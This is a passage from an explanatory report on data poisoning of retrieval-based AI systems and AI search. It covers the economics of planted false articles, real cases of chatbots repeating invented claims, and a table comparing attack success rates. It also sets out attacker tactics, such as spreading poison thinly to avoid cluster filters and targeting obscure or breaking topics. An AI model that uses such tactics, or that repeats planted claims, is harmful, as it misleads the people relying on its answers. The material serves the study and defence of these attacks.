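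Some of these forecasts would have flipped without any false content. After allowing for random variation and the effect of neutral articles, one false article per question accounts for 26 to 44 flips out of 100 questions, and five per question account for about 9 out of 20. Ten per question account for at most 6 out of 10, assuming that ten neutral articles flip at least as many forecasts as five. An attacker with 100 false articles therefore still flips the most forecasts by placing one on each question.

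A defence that takes the median of separate forecasts can reverse this. With it, the flip rates were 18% for one false article and 52% for five. Above the noise floor of 12%, 100 articles would cause about 6 flips if spread one per question and 8 if grouped in fives. The difference is small and might disappear in a test with neutral articles.

An attacker may also care about only one question, such as one whose answer they have bet on. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, before the poisoning, the system gave a 15% chance that Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. Five invented articles raised this to 95%.

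Spreading false texts thinly also hides them from filters that look for clusters of similar texts.

### The cost of a changed answer

Marketing firms already sell placement in AI answers, under the name generative engine optimisation. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers advertising prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. As a test, they paid one vendor $14 to promote a made-up imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the made-up details.

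That comes to about $1.08 per post. If articles meant to flip forecasts cost the same, each successful flip would cost about $1.90 with one article per question, $7.30 with five and $12 with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine a price from Chinese websites with success rates from a simulated news archive. The purchase was also a single case, on a subject with no competing pages.

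The number of people who ask the question matters too. If each text costs c and A people ask while the texts are available, the cost per wrong answer is roughly

c × N / (S(N) × A)

An attacker may therefore find it worthwhile to write five texts about a question that 10,000 people ask, even if writing one text on each of five obscure questions would change more answers per text. But poisoned texts about popular questions usually compete with more correct pages, which lowers S(N). The easiest targets are probably subjects that suddenly attract interest before much reliable information exists, such as a breaking news story or a new product.

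### Planted pages that changed real answers

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Futurism. Germain wrote that the trick is harder on some subjects (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, reposted by SoylentNews). Google later changed its spam rules to forbid attempts to manipulate AI answers, but similar tricks still worked afterwards, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua (*AI-чатботи легко обманути*).

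Germain's single article did better than the 40 WordPress posts by Liu and colleagues. This may be because his site had a better standing with search engines than a new blog, or because the tools differed.

A medical case shows that chatbots may repeat false claims despite obvious warnings in the source. A researcher posted two papers online about an invented eye condition, bixonimania, and one stated outright that it was made up. ThePrint reports that within weeks, by mid-April 2024, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real. According to NDTV, other scientists cited the papers in a medical journal, and the chatbots' answers began to change after the researcher described the experiment publicly. Responses differed when The Decoder looked at a parody paper about another fake disease. Google's AI summary presented the disease as real, but ChatGPT identified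 the paper as a joke.

In these cases, no correct page contradicted the false one. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test that included a correct page. Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, invented a brand, gave it an official FAQ page, and then planted conflicting stories elsewhere. Five AI tools, including Gemini and Copilot, favored a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium over the official page. PPC Land points out that the investigation also debunked some of the other lies, which made its own lies seem more credible. CorruptRAG's texts similarly give the model a reason to dismiss the competing answer.

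AI systems can give false answers about famous people too. In 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) attributes this to coordinated groups and describes a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers devoted to poisoning AI. It doesn't give the number of posts involved, so the case doesn't help locate a threshold.

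Such cases show that planted pages can change answers, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because people seldom publicise failed attempts. An attack can also be feasible without anyone using it. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter image datasets by buying expired web domains, but when they searched two large datasets for signs that someone had done so maliciously, they found none.

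### Propaganda networks

The largest known effort of this kind is probably the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. Investigations summarised in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model whose developers filtered such sites out of its training data, found more than 190 sites in the network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The articles were apparently meant more for AI training data than for human readers. In a 2025 audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

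That figure is weaker evidence of poisoning than it seems. It comes from questions about the network's claims, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. Other outlets also spread many of the same claims, so a chatbot could have learned them there. Repeating an audit doesn't solve the problem, because the products also change. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) describes tests of three chatbots on Russia's war in Ukraine in October 2023 and May 2024. Between the two rounds, Google replaced the model behind its chatbot, so any change in the chatbot's answers could have come from the new model.

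To isolate a network's effect, auditors would need claims that appear nowhere else, like the invented details that Liu and colleagues planted. Those details seldom appeared in answers on the topic that people were already debating. This suggests that a network would have little effect on well-covered subjects and more on obscure ones, although one topic is a small sample and the network publishes vastly more articles.

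Fewer than 3.6 million articles might also have been enough. If returns diminish as they do in the experiments, most articles that repeat the same claim add little. A large output may be more useful for covering many subjects in many languages.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

The measured success rates range from under 10% to above 95%, largely because the experiments gave the attacker different advantages.

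| Experiment | What the attacker had from the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, one text, HotpotQA | Write access and the exact question | 98% of answers gave the target answer |
| News forecaster, one article | A place in the archive and the question | 56% of eligible forecasts flipped |
| Open research agents, one document | A place among the search results | 55% of reports adopted the false conclusion |
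| Building regulations, five texts | Write access and the question | 24% of answers gave only the attacker's value |
| Research agents, one altered page | An edit that moderators leave in place | 22–37% of reports mentioned the invented product or service |
| The same attack, supplement questions | An edit that moderators leave in place | 10% of reports mentioned the invented supplement |
| Ten live AI search tools | Ordinary user accounts | 7.5% of answers repeated invented details |

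The lower rates mostly come from tests where the attacker had to complete more of the steps. For the supplement questions, the altered text reached the agent 21.5% of the time and appeared in the report in 46.5% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 10%. If moderators removed half of such comments before an agent read them, the rate would be about 5%. The building regulations test is an exception. The poison always reached the model, but clear official guidance contradicted it, and the scoring rule was strict.

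The results also measure different kinds of success. An agent that adds an invented restaurant to a list of real ones has made a smaller mistake than one that adopts a false conclusion. The 7.5% rate includes days before the tools had found the articles, so it could be higher for an older page.

The live search tests most closely resemble what the public uses, or at least what it used in March and April 2026. The altered-page experiments used real search results but an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The building-regulation study is closer to an organisation's internal assistant, where a few documents state the correct answer plainly. The benchmark tests mainly show what could happen once an attacker has write access and knows the question.

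Easy access and high success rates seldom occur together, though arguments that the risk is serious often combine the open web's easy access with the high success rates from benchmarks. Anyone can publish on the web, but a new page has to compete with other pages for attention. Poison in a private knowledge base may be much more effective, but most outsiders can't put it there. Email archives are an exception, since anyone can send a message. Obscure subjects on the open web are another, because anyone can publish a page and there are few correct pages to compete with it.
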